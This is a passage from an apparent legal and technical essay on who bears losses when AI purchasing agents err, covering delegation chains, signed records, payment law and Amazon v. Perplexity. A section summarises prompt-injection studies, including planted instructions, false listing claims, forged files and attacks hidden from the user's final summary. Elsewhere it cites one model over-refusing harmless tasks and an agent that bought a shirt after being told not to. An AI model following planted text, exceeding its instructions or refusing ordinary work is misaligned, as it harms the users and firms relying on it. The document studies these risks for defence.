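The check would also make it harder for some sellers to claim good faith. Unlike a negotiable note, which the Pennsylvania court called "a courier without luggage", a delegation chain includes the earlier grants. A seller who has received all three grants can see that B had $4,000 and tried to pass on $6,000. By analogy with the law of notes, that seller had reason to know of the defect and would not qualify for protection, even if it never ran the check. A seller who received only C's name and a server's assurance would have a better argument, because it never received the evidence of B's mistake.

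## What a valid chain does not prove

Comparing each grant with the one before it catches B's false $6,000 grant, though not an order that C had permission to place but should not have placed.

Suppose the company wants paper for its printers. C looks up the printer model on a web page that wrongly lists A3 as the model's paper size. C orders $1,500 of A3 paper, which doesn't fit. The chain passes every check of signatures, limits, expiry, cancellation and possession of C's key. The seller and the type of goods are permitted, the total matches the advertised price, and the seller's software accepts the order. The company accepts that all these records are genuine but objects that it wanted paper its printers could use.

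### The confused deputy

A program can misuse real authority without anyone forging anything. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler which file to use for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

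Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and could not keep the two apart. His remedy was the capability, the kind of unforgeable token that attenuating tokens are based on. The user would have to give the compiler a token that identified the output file and allowed writing to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have caused the damage.

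C could become a confused deputy if it also bought goods for another client. A message from that client might lead C to charge the client's goods to the company. Attenuating tokens reduce this risk because C must attach a particular chain of grants to each order. But C holds both chains and could attach the wrong one. The tokens don't help with the A3 paper, because C used the company's authority for the company's own job.

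A series of permitted steps can also add up to something forbidden. C might have permission to read suppliers' quotes and to write to suppliers, and a planted message could lead it to send one supplier's quote to a competing supplier. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a study of AI agents that handle trade documents, lists this among the threats its design does not address. The system checks each action separately, so it cannot detect a harmful plan whose steps are all permitted.

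### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, text that an AI agent reads changes the agent's behavior. An attacker often puts the text in a web page, email or document that the agent will come across. The AI model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text and may not reliably tell them apart. False information can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, as the printer page did.

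*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measures how often planted instructions succeed when one AI agent assigns work to two to four specialists. In 949 cases per model, without special defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time with GPT-4.1, 24.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 percent with Claude Fable 5. None succeeded with GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks, which may partly explain its low rate.

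An agent that resists instructions may still be misled by false claims. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested whether a false claim in a product listing would make a shopping agent choose a more expensive product. The claim worked on GPT-5.5 in 41.1 percent of cases, on 17 Google models in 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and on Claude Opus 5 in 1.2 percent. In a marketplace where a coordinator chose among several AI agents, the claim succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Without it, the coordinator never chose the more expensive product.

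Passing work to a weaker model can add to the risk. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, hid forged records among genuine files and asked two coding products, Claude Code and Codex, questions about them. With one set of forgeries, Claude Code's strong model gave the false answer once in 180 questions when it searched the files itself, 75 times when it sent a weaker model to search, and never when it sent an equally strong one. The weaker model's summaries often left out the signs of forgery. But another type of forgery fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 cases even when it worked alone.

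This matters to the company because the firm that runs C chooses C's model. The grants record C's key and limits, but not whether C is easier or harder to fool than A.

None of these rates is the probability that an ordinary purchase will go wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models working alone. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent succeeded, depending on the model. The organisers call this an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants knew more about their targets than most attackers would. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports much higher rates in another setting, where GPT-6-generation models controlled robot arms and planted instructions succeeded in 82 to 91 percent of cases.

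Signing messages solves only part of the problem, because an AI agent that believes a false document still signs its messages as usual. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six AI agents built on models from 2024. Signatures cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent, but attacks through documents and other outside data still succeeded 43 percent of the time.

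A defence called CaMeL uses one model to plan the work from the user's instructions alone and another, which cannot take any action, to read untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. If A copies text from a web page into its message to B, B treats that text as an instruction from its user. They therefore sent instructions and data through separate channels. No attack in their test then succeeded, but the agents completed fewer tasks. On a separate set of professional tasks, the success rate fell by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about 14 for the two strongest models.

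Even this defence would probably not have prevented the A3 order. C planned to look up the paper size and then order that size, and the web page supplied the wrong size without changing the plan.

### Four questions in one dispute

The company and the seller could argue about this order for a long time while answering different questions.

| Question | Main evidence | Answer for the A3 paper |
|---|---|---|
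| Who acted? | Keys and signatures | C's key signed the order |
| What did the company permit? | The chain of grants | Up to $1,500 of paper |
| What did the company intend? | Instructions, messages and past purchases | Paper that fits its printers |
| Did C do the work properly? | What C read and checked | Debatable, since C relied on one web page |

The law firm FBT Gibbons gives a similar example. A user tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. It follows its substitution rule and stays under its spending limit, and the merchant delivers the goods. These facts do not settle whether the instruction to reorder "the usual toner" authorized a different product, a new merchant and a delivery premium. FBT Gibbons argues that permissions written for software cannot fully replace the legal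 idea of authority, which also depends on what the user communicated and how much discretion the agent had.

Software can check whether an order is within a limit, but it can only estimate whether the order is what someone wanted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) points out that this uncertainty remains after the purchase, because a user's later approval may show only that the result was tolerable. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google, which they think suggests that someone has verified what the user wanted. They consider the standard's cryptography sound, since it ties a purchase to an approved amount, merchant and period.

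Bhatia and Neuman would report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, explicitly uncertain score for the user's intention. Actions that are hard to reverse would need a higher score. They admit that nobody can properly calibrate the score, because there is no certain record of intentions to test it against. Asking the user about every doubtful case risks making them approve requests automatically.

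Stopping a doubtful transaction can also do harm. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a user's AI agent pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's AI agent then demands biometric data and a full bank history. A security program correctly blocks the request and ends the process, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate.

Louck and colleagues tested a more limited warning, which prompts the user to confirm a purchase when the user has set no budget and the AI agent chooses the more expensive of two suitable products. In one test, the warning flagged all 68 successful attacks, while checks on the signed orders rejected none. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had set no budget. It interrupted none of the eight with a budget, because it treats a budget as approval to spend. C's $1,500 limit could therefore prevent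 a warning that might have protected the company.

How well C does its work is a separate matter from what the company intended. C could buy exactly the right paper for $1,500 when another permitted seller charged $900. The company would then have a complaint against the firm that runs C, but hardly a reason not to pay the seller. C could also check several reputable sources, find the same error in all of them, and buy paper that the company didn't want.

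### Signing what each AI agent sent

When the boxes arrive, the company will want to know where the mistake began. B's grant proves that C was authorized to spend $1,500, but not what B asked C to buy. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signed records that could help. Each firm's server computes a hash of whatever its AI agent sends out, then signs the hash together with the time, the firm's identity and a reference to the previous record. The agent never holds the signing key, so a planted instruction cannot make it sign a false record.

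Liu and Yu compare three ways to link these records:

- **Signed list.** Each new record contains the hash of the previous one, and the firm that adds the record signs it.
- **Hash chain.** Each new record contains a single hash that covers all the earlier records. Again, only the firm that adds the record signs it.
- **Co-signed graph.** When work passes from one firm to another, both firms sign the link between their records.

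If all the keys are secret, each design can detect a missing, altered or transplanted record. The software rejected all 27,000 invalid presentations that Liu and Yu created. They treat this as evidence that the software follows its rules, not as proof that nobody can defeat it.

A thief who steals the key of the firm that runs C could create a record of a job that B never gave C and attach it to a genuine record from B. The signed list and the hash chain would accept the link because neither needs a signature from B's firm, but the co-signed graph would reject it. Accepting the link is like letting the person who receives a cheque write the previous holder's endorsement. The co-signed graph also fails if the thief has both firms' keys, and it gives no extra protection when work passes between AI agents at the same firm.

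The additional signature takes little time. Checking the links took an average of about 0.02 milliseconds for the signed list, 0.07 for the hash chain and 0.5 for the co-signed graph. In a test of 30 tasks with a working AI model, the average task took 813 milliseconds with the co-signed graph and 771 with no records. However, the firm handing over the work must be online to sign, or the hand-off fails. Liu and Yu ran all the "firms" themselves, so the tests don't show how well independent companies would cooperate.

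These records could narrow down the source of the A3 order. If B's signed message names the printer model and C's signed order asks for A3 paper, the mistake came from C. If B's message already asked for A3, the mistake came from B or from someone earlier. This check works only if somebody kept the messages themselves, because nobody can reconstruct a message from its hash.

The records cannot show why C chose A3. The web page came from outside the chain, and its owner may have changed it since. A signature also doesn't show that an output was sensible or harmless, and a dishonest firm could sign a false account of what its own AI agent sent.

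### What a complete record reveals

A record detailed enough to explain a purchase may reveal much more than the seller needs. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an AI agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received the full instructions would learn all of this. If the same identifier appeared in records at other services, those services could connect the trip with the person's other activities.

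Companies also have secrets other than the partners and limits that a chain can show. Lee and Lee note that even the column names and sample values in a firm's trade data can disclose how its business is organised. Tomašev and colleagues write that a firm may lose a competitive advantage if it has to show how it did a job.

Sending a summary instead does not fully solve the problem. Suppose A passes on a score for how well an order matches the company's wishes. Bhatia and Neuman argue that another firm cannot interpret this score without the conversation behind it, and sharing that conversation would expose A's private logs. They consider a score alone worse than none if the recipient simply trusts it.

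Selective disclosure lets the holder of a signed record reveal some parts and hide others. The issuer adds random characters to each field, computes a separate hash for each one, and signs the hashes. The random characters prevent anyone from discovering a hidden $4,000 limit by hashing likely amounts. AP2's mandates already use this method, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). The company could show C's limit to a seller and keep other details hidden. If a dispute followed, it could reveal the hidden fields to an arbitrator, who could check them against the signed hashes.

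But a seller who cannot see B's limit cannot check that C's is no higher. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the example of proving that one is over 18 without revealing a date of birth. Similarly, the company could in principle prove that each limit in the chain is no higher than the one before it, without revealing the limits. Such a proof would still concern only permission, and an investigator would have little to examine unless someone had kept the original records.

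### Deceived about the deal or about the document

Under the law of notes, the bakery has to pay a good-faith holder even if the oven seller lied about the oven. But someone who signed a note believing it was a receipt, with no reasonable opportunity to learn the truth, does not have to pay. Applying this distinction to AI agents is an analogy, not existing law.

The A3 order is more like the bakery's note. C knew that it was ordering $1,500 of A3 paper from this seller and was wrong only about the printer. By this reasoning, the company should pay an honest seller and then pursue whoever wrote the page or the firm that runs C. The employee-fraud rule for cheques supports the same result, since it puts the loss on the business that entrusted someone with the work. If the seller itself planted the false information, it could not claim good faith.

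The analogy is imperfect because the seller dealt directly with C rather than taking over an existing promise from someone else, so any protection would come from ordinary contract law. In the United States, if someone outside the contract told the lie, that law generally protects an honest party who has relied on the contract, such as a seller who has shipped the goods.

A different attack would be closer to the false receipt. Suppose planted text leads C to sign a binding order, while C's instructions and its report to the company describe only a request for a price. Nobody at the company meant to buy anything, but the company would also have to show that it had no reasonable opportunity to learn what C was signing. This defence would probably fail, because a business could have used a separate program to compare each document with C's instructions before C signed it.

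A consumer, who may see only a short summary on a phone, would have a better argument. In most of the scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted as successful only if the AI agent's final message hid it. A consumer could read such a message in full and still not discover the order.

The result may depend on whether the test is what the consumer could have learned or what the AI agent could have learned. If the agent's access to the document counts as the consumer's, the defence would rarely succeed, because the agent had the whole order available when it signed. If only the consumer's knowledge counts, consumers could strengthen their defence by never reading what their agents sign, and sellers could not safely accept automatic orders.

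## Who pays today when an AI agent's payment goes wrong

A court could take years to decide whether the company owes the seller for the A3 paper. In the meantime, who bears the $1,500 loss depends largely on how the company paid. Bank transfers and cards have different rules for disputed payments, so the same order can leave the loss with the buyer, a bank or the seller. Legislators and card networks wrote most of these rules before software could make purchases.

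Some products avoid the hardest cases by keeping a person involved. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets AI agents pay merchants only after the user approves each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects this safeguard to disappear, since having to approve every purchase removes much of the point of having an AI agent.

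### Transfers from a consumer's account

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit card payments and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. If a thief uses the customer's card or code, the bank bears the loss above a cap that depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem.

| When the customer tells the bank | What the customer can lose |
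|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | Up to $50 |
| Later than that | Up to $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Also any transfers made after the 60 days and before the report |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation gives the example of a customer whose card is stolen on Monday and who finds out that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer bears $50 of Tuesday's loss and $450 of Thursday's, a total of $500. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer would bear only $150. Under the statute, to charge the customer for the later loss, the bank has to show that a prompt report would have prevented it.

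BankersOnline's *Reg E Unauthorized Transactions Liability* applies the 60-day rule to a customer whose secretary paid her own bills from the customer's account. The customer bears the loss from transfers made after the 60 days, and the bank bears the rest. The result would probably be different if the customer had given the secretary a card or passcode.

The reason is an exception in the definition of an unauthorised transfer. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define it as a transfer that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised to make them. According to the CFPB, an access device is a card, code or other means of getting into the account.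 So if a customer lends a friend a debit card and PIN to withdraw $50, and the friend withdraws $400, the customer bears the full $400.

The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled, between customers and their banks, that an AI agent counts as such a friend. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, customers who share their credentials with a person or an AI agent are liable for the resulting payments, unless they have told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank has broken its own security procedures.

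The customer probably bears the loss when their own AI agent spends too much, even though the exception concerns a "person" and an AI agent is software. If the AI agent is only the customer's tool, then the customer started the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. If the relevant person is the firm that runs the AI agent, the exception applies because the customer gave that firm the means of access.

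Suppose an individual, instead of the company, gave A access to a bank account, and the access reached C through B. The customer has a better argument about C, because the customer never gave C access directly. A bank could reply that a customer who lets A use helpers has furnished access to the helpers too, but Regulation E has no rule about access that passes through a chain.

Planted instructions raise another difficulty. The official comments treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But a stranger who tricks A into sending money never obtains the device, because A makes the transfer itself with access the customer willingly gave it.

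Customers can limit their exposure by telling the bank that an AI agent may no longer make payments. Switching off the permission in the agent's settings may not be enough, because the exception depends on the customer notifying the bank.

### Transfers from a company's account

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most electronic transfers between businesses, and under it a company can owe its bank for a payment that nobody at the company authorised.

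If the company and the bank have agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders, an order that passes the check counts as the company's own, "whether or not authorized", under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed the procedure and any written instructions restricting which orders it may accept.

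Suppose the company and its bank agree that every order must carry a digital signature and a one-time code. A thief takes control of the company's payment software and sends an order for $1,500 with both. If the bank checks them as agreed, the company bears the loss. If the bank forgets to check the code, it generally cannot rely on the agreement and must refund the $1,500 with interest.

A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, considering the size and frequency of the company's usual payments, what the company told the bank it wanted, and what similar banks and customers use. A company that rejects a reasonable procedure because it is inconvenient, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to accept the risk is bound by its choice.

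Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout* gives a practical reason for protecting banks: commerce would become very slow if they had to review each payment by hand. The rule resembles the cheque-writing machine contract, in which the company agreed to pay for any cheque the machine produced, but Article 4A adds a test of whether the arrangement was reasonable.

Under section 4A-203, the company can recover only if it proves that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got into its systems or obtained the necessary information from a source it controlled. Whether the company was careless is irrelevant. Under the cheque rules, a bank that wants to blame a careless customer has to prove the carelessness, but here the company has to prove that the leak was somewhere else, which is hard if its AI agent held the credentials.

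The outcome is less clear if the thief stole the credentials from the firm that runs B. The bank could argue that the company had entrusted B with payments. The company could reply that it neither chose B nor controlled B's systems. Section 4A-203 was drafted for employees and computers, and an outside firm's AI agent two steps down a chain does not fit easily into either category.

The written instructions matter most for spending limits. If the company has validly instructed its bank to reject any order above $1,500 from C, and the bank accepts one for $2,200, the bank cannot use the security procedure to make the company pay. If the limit appears only in the mandate between B and C, the bank has no reason to know about it, and the company will usually bear the loss.

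### Cards and chargebacks

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the card networks often waive even that. The cap also covers business cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree with the issuer to give it up. But credit card rules define authority more broadly than Regulation E does. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an AI agent that exceeded its limits.

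The more important difference is the chargeback, in which a bank reverses a card payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* describes how the loss passes to the seller. If a thief uses C's card details to buy $1,500 of goods and the cardholder complains, the card's issuer refunds the cardholder. Under the card network's rules, the issuer can then take the money from the seller's bank, called the acquirer, which takes it from the seller. The seller loses both the goods and the payment unless it can produce enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

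The result resembles that of the carpenter's cheque, where the loss moved back through two banks to the shopkeeper who had dealt with the thief. But the seller here may have had much less chance of noticing anything wrong, because the same data could have come from C.

A consumer disappointed by a genuine purchase can also turn to Regulation Z, the main federal rule on consumer credit, which lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin warns that a consumer who simply dislikes what an AI agent chose has a reason to describe the problem this way. In Goodwin's example, an AI agent books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and check in bags again. The booking meets every condition the passenger set, but the passenger may still call it unauthorised, since any traveller would want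 a ticket they could use.

Sellers usually bear the cost when an AI agent's payment is disputed, and payment processors may penalise or drop a seller with too many disputes. A large seller can make the AI agent's provider accept the risk by contract, but a small shop often lacks the bargaining power to do so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that sellers who can't reliably prove a payment was authorised will use their existing fraud tools to block AI agents.

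### What the card networks require

Visa and Mastercard have responded mainly by making AI agents easier to identify. According to Goodwin, Visa requires firms that provide agent payments to register with the network, confirm the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard uses a special token to link a particular AI agent to a consumer's account and the permissions the consumer has given.

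A provider that follows the network's rules is likely to avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions. The rules therefore do not determine whether the user or the provider ultimately bears the loss. They also do little about an unwanted purchase if the AI agent is registered and the payment is within its limit.

American Express introduced cover in 2026 for purchases made by registered AI agents. This kind of cover gives cardholders a remedy without requiring them to prove who was at fault. But a company that registered agent A would not necessarily be covered for a purchase by agent C, which it did not choose and may never have heard of.

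### Britain and the European Union

Payment providers in the UK and EU generally have to apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; has, such as a phone; or is, such as a fingerprint.

An AI agent has no fingerprint to authenticate a payment with. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments* mentions a more basic problem, which is that the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. Someone who tells an AI agent to find the best price knows neither in advance.

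Lawyers have suggested several ways around this. The customer can complete the check once and let the AI agent use a token that records it. The customer can also add a shop to a list of trusted payees, after which payments to that shop need no check. The list would work well when an AI agent reorders paper from the usual supplier, but not when it searches for a new one.

Who pays depends partly on whether these methods satisfy the rules. A provider that fails to apply a required check normally has to refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. If the provider did apply the check, a customer whose card or device was stolen usually loses no more than £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU, but a grossly negligent customer can lose the full amount. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) finds no current rule that explicitly covers authentication by anyone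 other than a human.

Britain has a separate rule for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. The customer's payment provider usually has to refund the customer and can recover half from the provider that received the money. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, with a cap of £85,000.

Freshfields suggests that regulators might divide losses from AI agents in the same way. The present scheme would be hard to apply, because a criminal who plants instructions in an email deceives the AI agent, and the customer may know nothing about the payment. The scheme also covers only fraud, so it does not cover a customer whose AI agent buys too much from an honest shop.

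Pinsent Masons reports that there is no guidance on who is liable for ordinary mistakes, such as when an AI agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misunderstands an instruction. It advises firms to settle these questions in their contracts. Such contracts could help a bank recover money from the agent's developer, but they would not bind a customer who never agreed to them.

### What Google's payment protocol adds

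Most of these rules depend on whether somebody authorised the payment, and a seller may have little evidence of that. Google's AP2 standard is meant to provide it. A purchase that the user does not approve at the checkout works roughly like this:

1. The user signs an open mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers.
2. The AI agent picks the goods, and the seller signs the contents and price of the finished order.
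3. The AI agent signs a closed mandate for that order.
4. The seller receives the mandates and checks that the order is within the user's limits.
5. The card network and the user's bank receive a payment mandate, which covers the amount and the payee and links the payment to the order.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes an early version in which the record of the user's instructions was called an Intent Mandate and the record of the specific purchase was called a Cart Mandate.

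If someone disputes the payment, the records can show that the user's key signed the limits, that the seller offered these goods at this price, and that the AI agent's key accepted the offer. This could help a seller defeat a chargeback by a cardholder who claims to know nothing about the purchase. Better evidence may therefore move some losses from sellers to cardholders, even though AP2 has no rule that does so.

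The records are less useful when an AI agent has genuine authority but makes the wrong purchase. In Fortune's example, a user asks an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the AI provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the user's task. A signed limit that forbade any purchase would help, but only if the software had correctly turned the user's words into that limit.

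In a harder example from Wagman, an AI agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's AI agent. Every merchant delivers what the AI agent ordered, and every payment is within the budget. The loss could fall on the user, the AI provider, the airline, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider, and Wagman finds no rule for deciding which of them bears it.

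That is true of the final division of the loss, but in the meantime the family has paid and bears the loss unless it recovers the money through a card dispute, a refund policy or a claim against the AI provider.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A seller that expects to lose chargebacks has a reason to refuse AI agents. Amazon has tried to do this by suing the AI company Perplexity, though mainly for other reasons. The case is the first in which a US appeals court has considered whose act it is when an AI agent shops, although the dispute is over access to a website rather than a payment.

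Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. The assistant shopped there anyway, without sending a signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

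In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, after calling the question close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon had also spent well over $5,000, the minimum loss the federal law requires, partly on employees' time building tools to block Comet.

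An earlier case gave the ruling some support. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a website revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, concluded from Chesney's order that a merchant's ban on an AI agent overrides the user's permission.

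The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March. The court vacated it on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all.

The reasoning depends on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. Smith classed the assistant as a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

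Smith had two further reasons for caution. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity had broken it, Amazon customers who used Perplexity's shopping assistant might have been accomplices to a crime.

The decision removes the March ruling but does not establish that a customer's permission can override a website's ban. The court did not have to decide that question because it found no access by Perplexity. Smith expressly left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

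Other AI agents may also work too differently to benefit. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises their operators to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their products use. C has such a connection if it runs on its operator's servers and contacts the seller from there.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request that the full court reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Muse's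 users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the store's Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers had agreed to.

The change of strategy puts more weight on what customers have promised. It also leaves sellers in a slightly awkward position, because a seller that wants a customer to pay for an AI agent's order benefits from treating the agent as the customer's tool. Smith treated Comet's assistant that way when ruling against Amazon. But Smith limited the ruling to access under the two hacking laws, so it does not decide who owes money for a purchase.

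### The four failures under each payment system

The table shows who is likely to bear the loss under the payment rules, before any claim against the firms that run the AI agents. In the columns for US consumer transfers and for the UK and EU, an individual replaces the company at the top of the chain. "Settled" means existing rules give a fairly clear answer, and "argued" means lawyers could reasonably defend more than one answer.

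| Failure | US consumer transfer | US business transfer | US credit card | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's grant from B is forged | Bank, above the customer's cap. Settled, unless A or B gave C access to the account | Company, if the bank followed the agreed procedure. Argued if the leak was at B's firm | Seller, through a chargeback. Settled, but what counts as proof of authority is argued | Payment provider. Settled, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
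| A thief copies C's token | Bank, above the customer's cap. Settled | Company, if the bank followed the agreed procedure. Argued if the leak was at C's firm | Seller, through a chargeback. Settled | Payment provider. Argued if it claims that the customer was grossly negligent |
| C spends $2,200 against a $1,500 limit | Probably the customer. Argued, because the customer gave access to A and not to C | Company, unless its bank had agreed to enforce the limit. Settled | Cardholder or seller, depending on C's apparent authority. Argued | No guidance. Argued |
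| C buys paper that doesn't fit | Customer. Settled between customer and bank | Company. Settled between company and bank | Cardholder if the goods match the order, though the seller may lose a dispute. Argued | Probably the customer. Argued |

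## Whether good-faith reliance on an AI agent should be protected

Payment rules settle who is out of pocket during a dispute, but not who should ultimately bear the loss. Suppose the seller ships $1,500 of paper in good faith on C's order, but somebody had forged the grant from B to C and has since vanished. Either the company pays for paper it never authorised anyone to buy, or the seller goes unpaid.

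Lawmakers disagree on the similar question of who keeps goods that an honest buyer bought from someone with no right to sell them. *247 Jurisdictions in the World Get the Good-Faith Purchase Problem Wrong* (2019) counts at least 23 versions of the rule. The buyer's honesty is sufficient under some versions and not required under others.

### The case for binding the company

The usual argument for protecting good-faith reliance is that legal agents would be of little use if outsiders had to check everything with the principal. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2001) quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1917 that people delegate authority precisely to avoid "constant recourse by third persons to the principal".

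Rasmusen gives the example of an 1863 cotton sale. A buyer's agent agreed to pay 40 cents a pound for 144 bales, although the buyer had privately told the agent to pay an average of 30 cents and not to take ownership until the cotton reached Memphis. Ninety bales burned before anyone could load them onto a boat, and the US Supreme Court made the buyer pay for them. Rasmusen explains that the seller could not practically have stopped to ask about the agent's instructions.

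Sellers who deal with AI agents are often in the same position. According to *Provable Authority*, a seller today generally cannot get compact, independently verifiable evidence that whoever places an order is currently authorized to place it. ChainIT sells a product in this area, but the engineers drafting new standards describe much the same problem.

Another argument is that the principal can do more than the seller to prevent mistakes. Rasmusen notes that a principal selects the agent, instructs it, rewards good work and monitors the results. It can also spread the cost of testing an agent over many purchases, while a seller may meet that agent only once. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies similar reasoning to customer-service chatbots, arguing that a business should bear the foreseeable risks of the tools it deploys and should not escape them with a standard disclaimer.

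Rasmusen rejects the simpler argument that the principal should pay because the agent works for the principal's benefit. An agent who makes buying cheaper also benefits the seller through more sales or better prices.

The argument from control is strong for A, which the company chose, but weak for C, which it did not choose. Even the company's control over A may be limited if Kolt (2026) is right to doubt that incentives and monitoring work well on AI agents. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that parties other than the user can be "shadow principals" of an AI agent, and that this undermines the aims of agency law. Lee would adapt agency law to deal with them rather than abandon it.

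Hand also thought the protection should have limits. He thought a principal should answer for an agent's minor deviations from the job, but that it might be unfair to extend this to a total departure. Ordering the wrong size of paper looks like a minor deviation. But if the grant to C is forged, C cannot have deviated from its job, because the company never gave it one.

### The case for leaving the loss with the seller

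There is less reason to protect a seller who could easily check an agent's authority but does not. In *Mussey v. Beecher*, an 1849 Massachusetts case that Rasmusen cites, a shop owner let an agent buy up to $2,000 of books. The agent had already spent more than that when he ordered from another bookseller and told him he was still under the limit. The court ruled for the shop owner.

Rasmusen's explanation is that a seller should verify an agent's claim when that costs less than stopping the agent from lying. But Rasmusen also describes a rule that protects the seller in a similar situation. A buyer tells a farmer that the buyer's agent may come to purchase one sheep. The agent uses up that authority by buying a sheep elsewhere, then buys another from the farmer. The buyer has to pay the farmer, who could not easily have known about the earlier purchase. The bookseller could not easily have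 known about the earlier books either, so the two results are hard to reconcile. A shared ledger of spending would remove the difficulty for AI agents, since any seller with access could look up how much of the limit remained.

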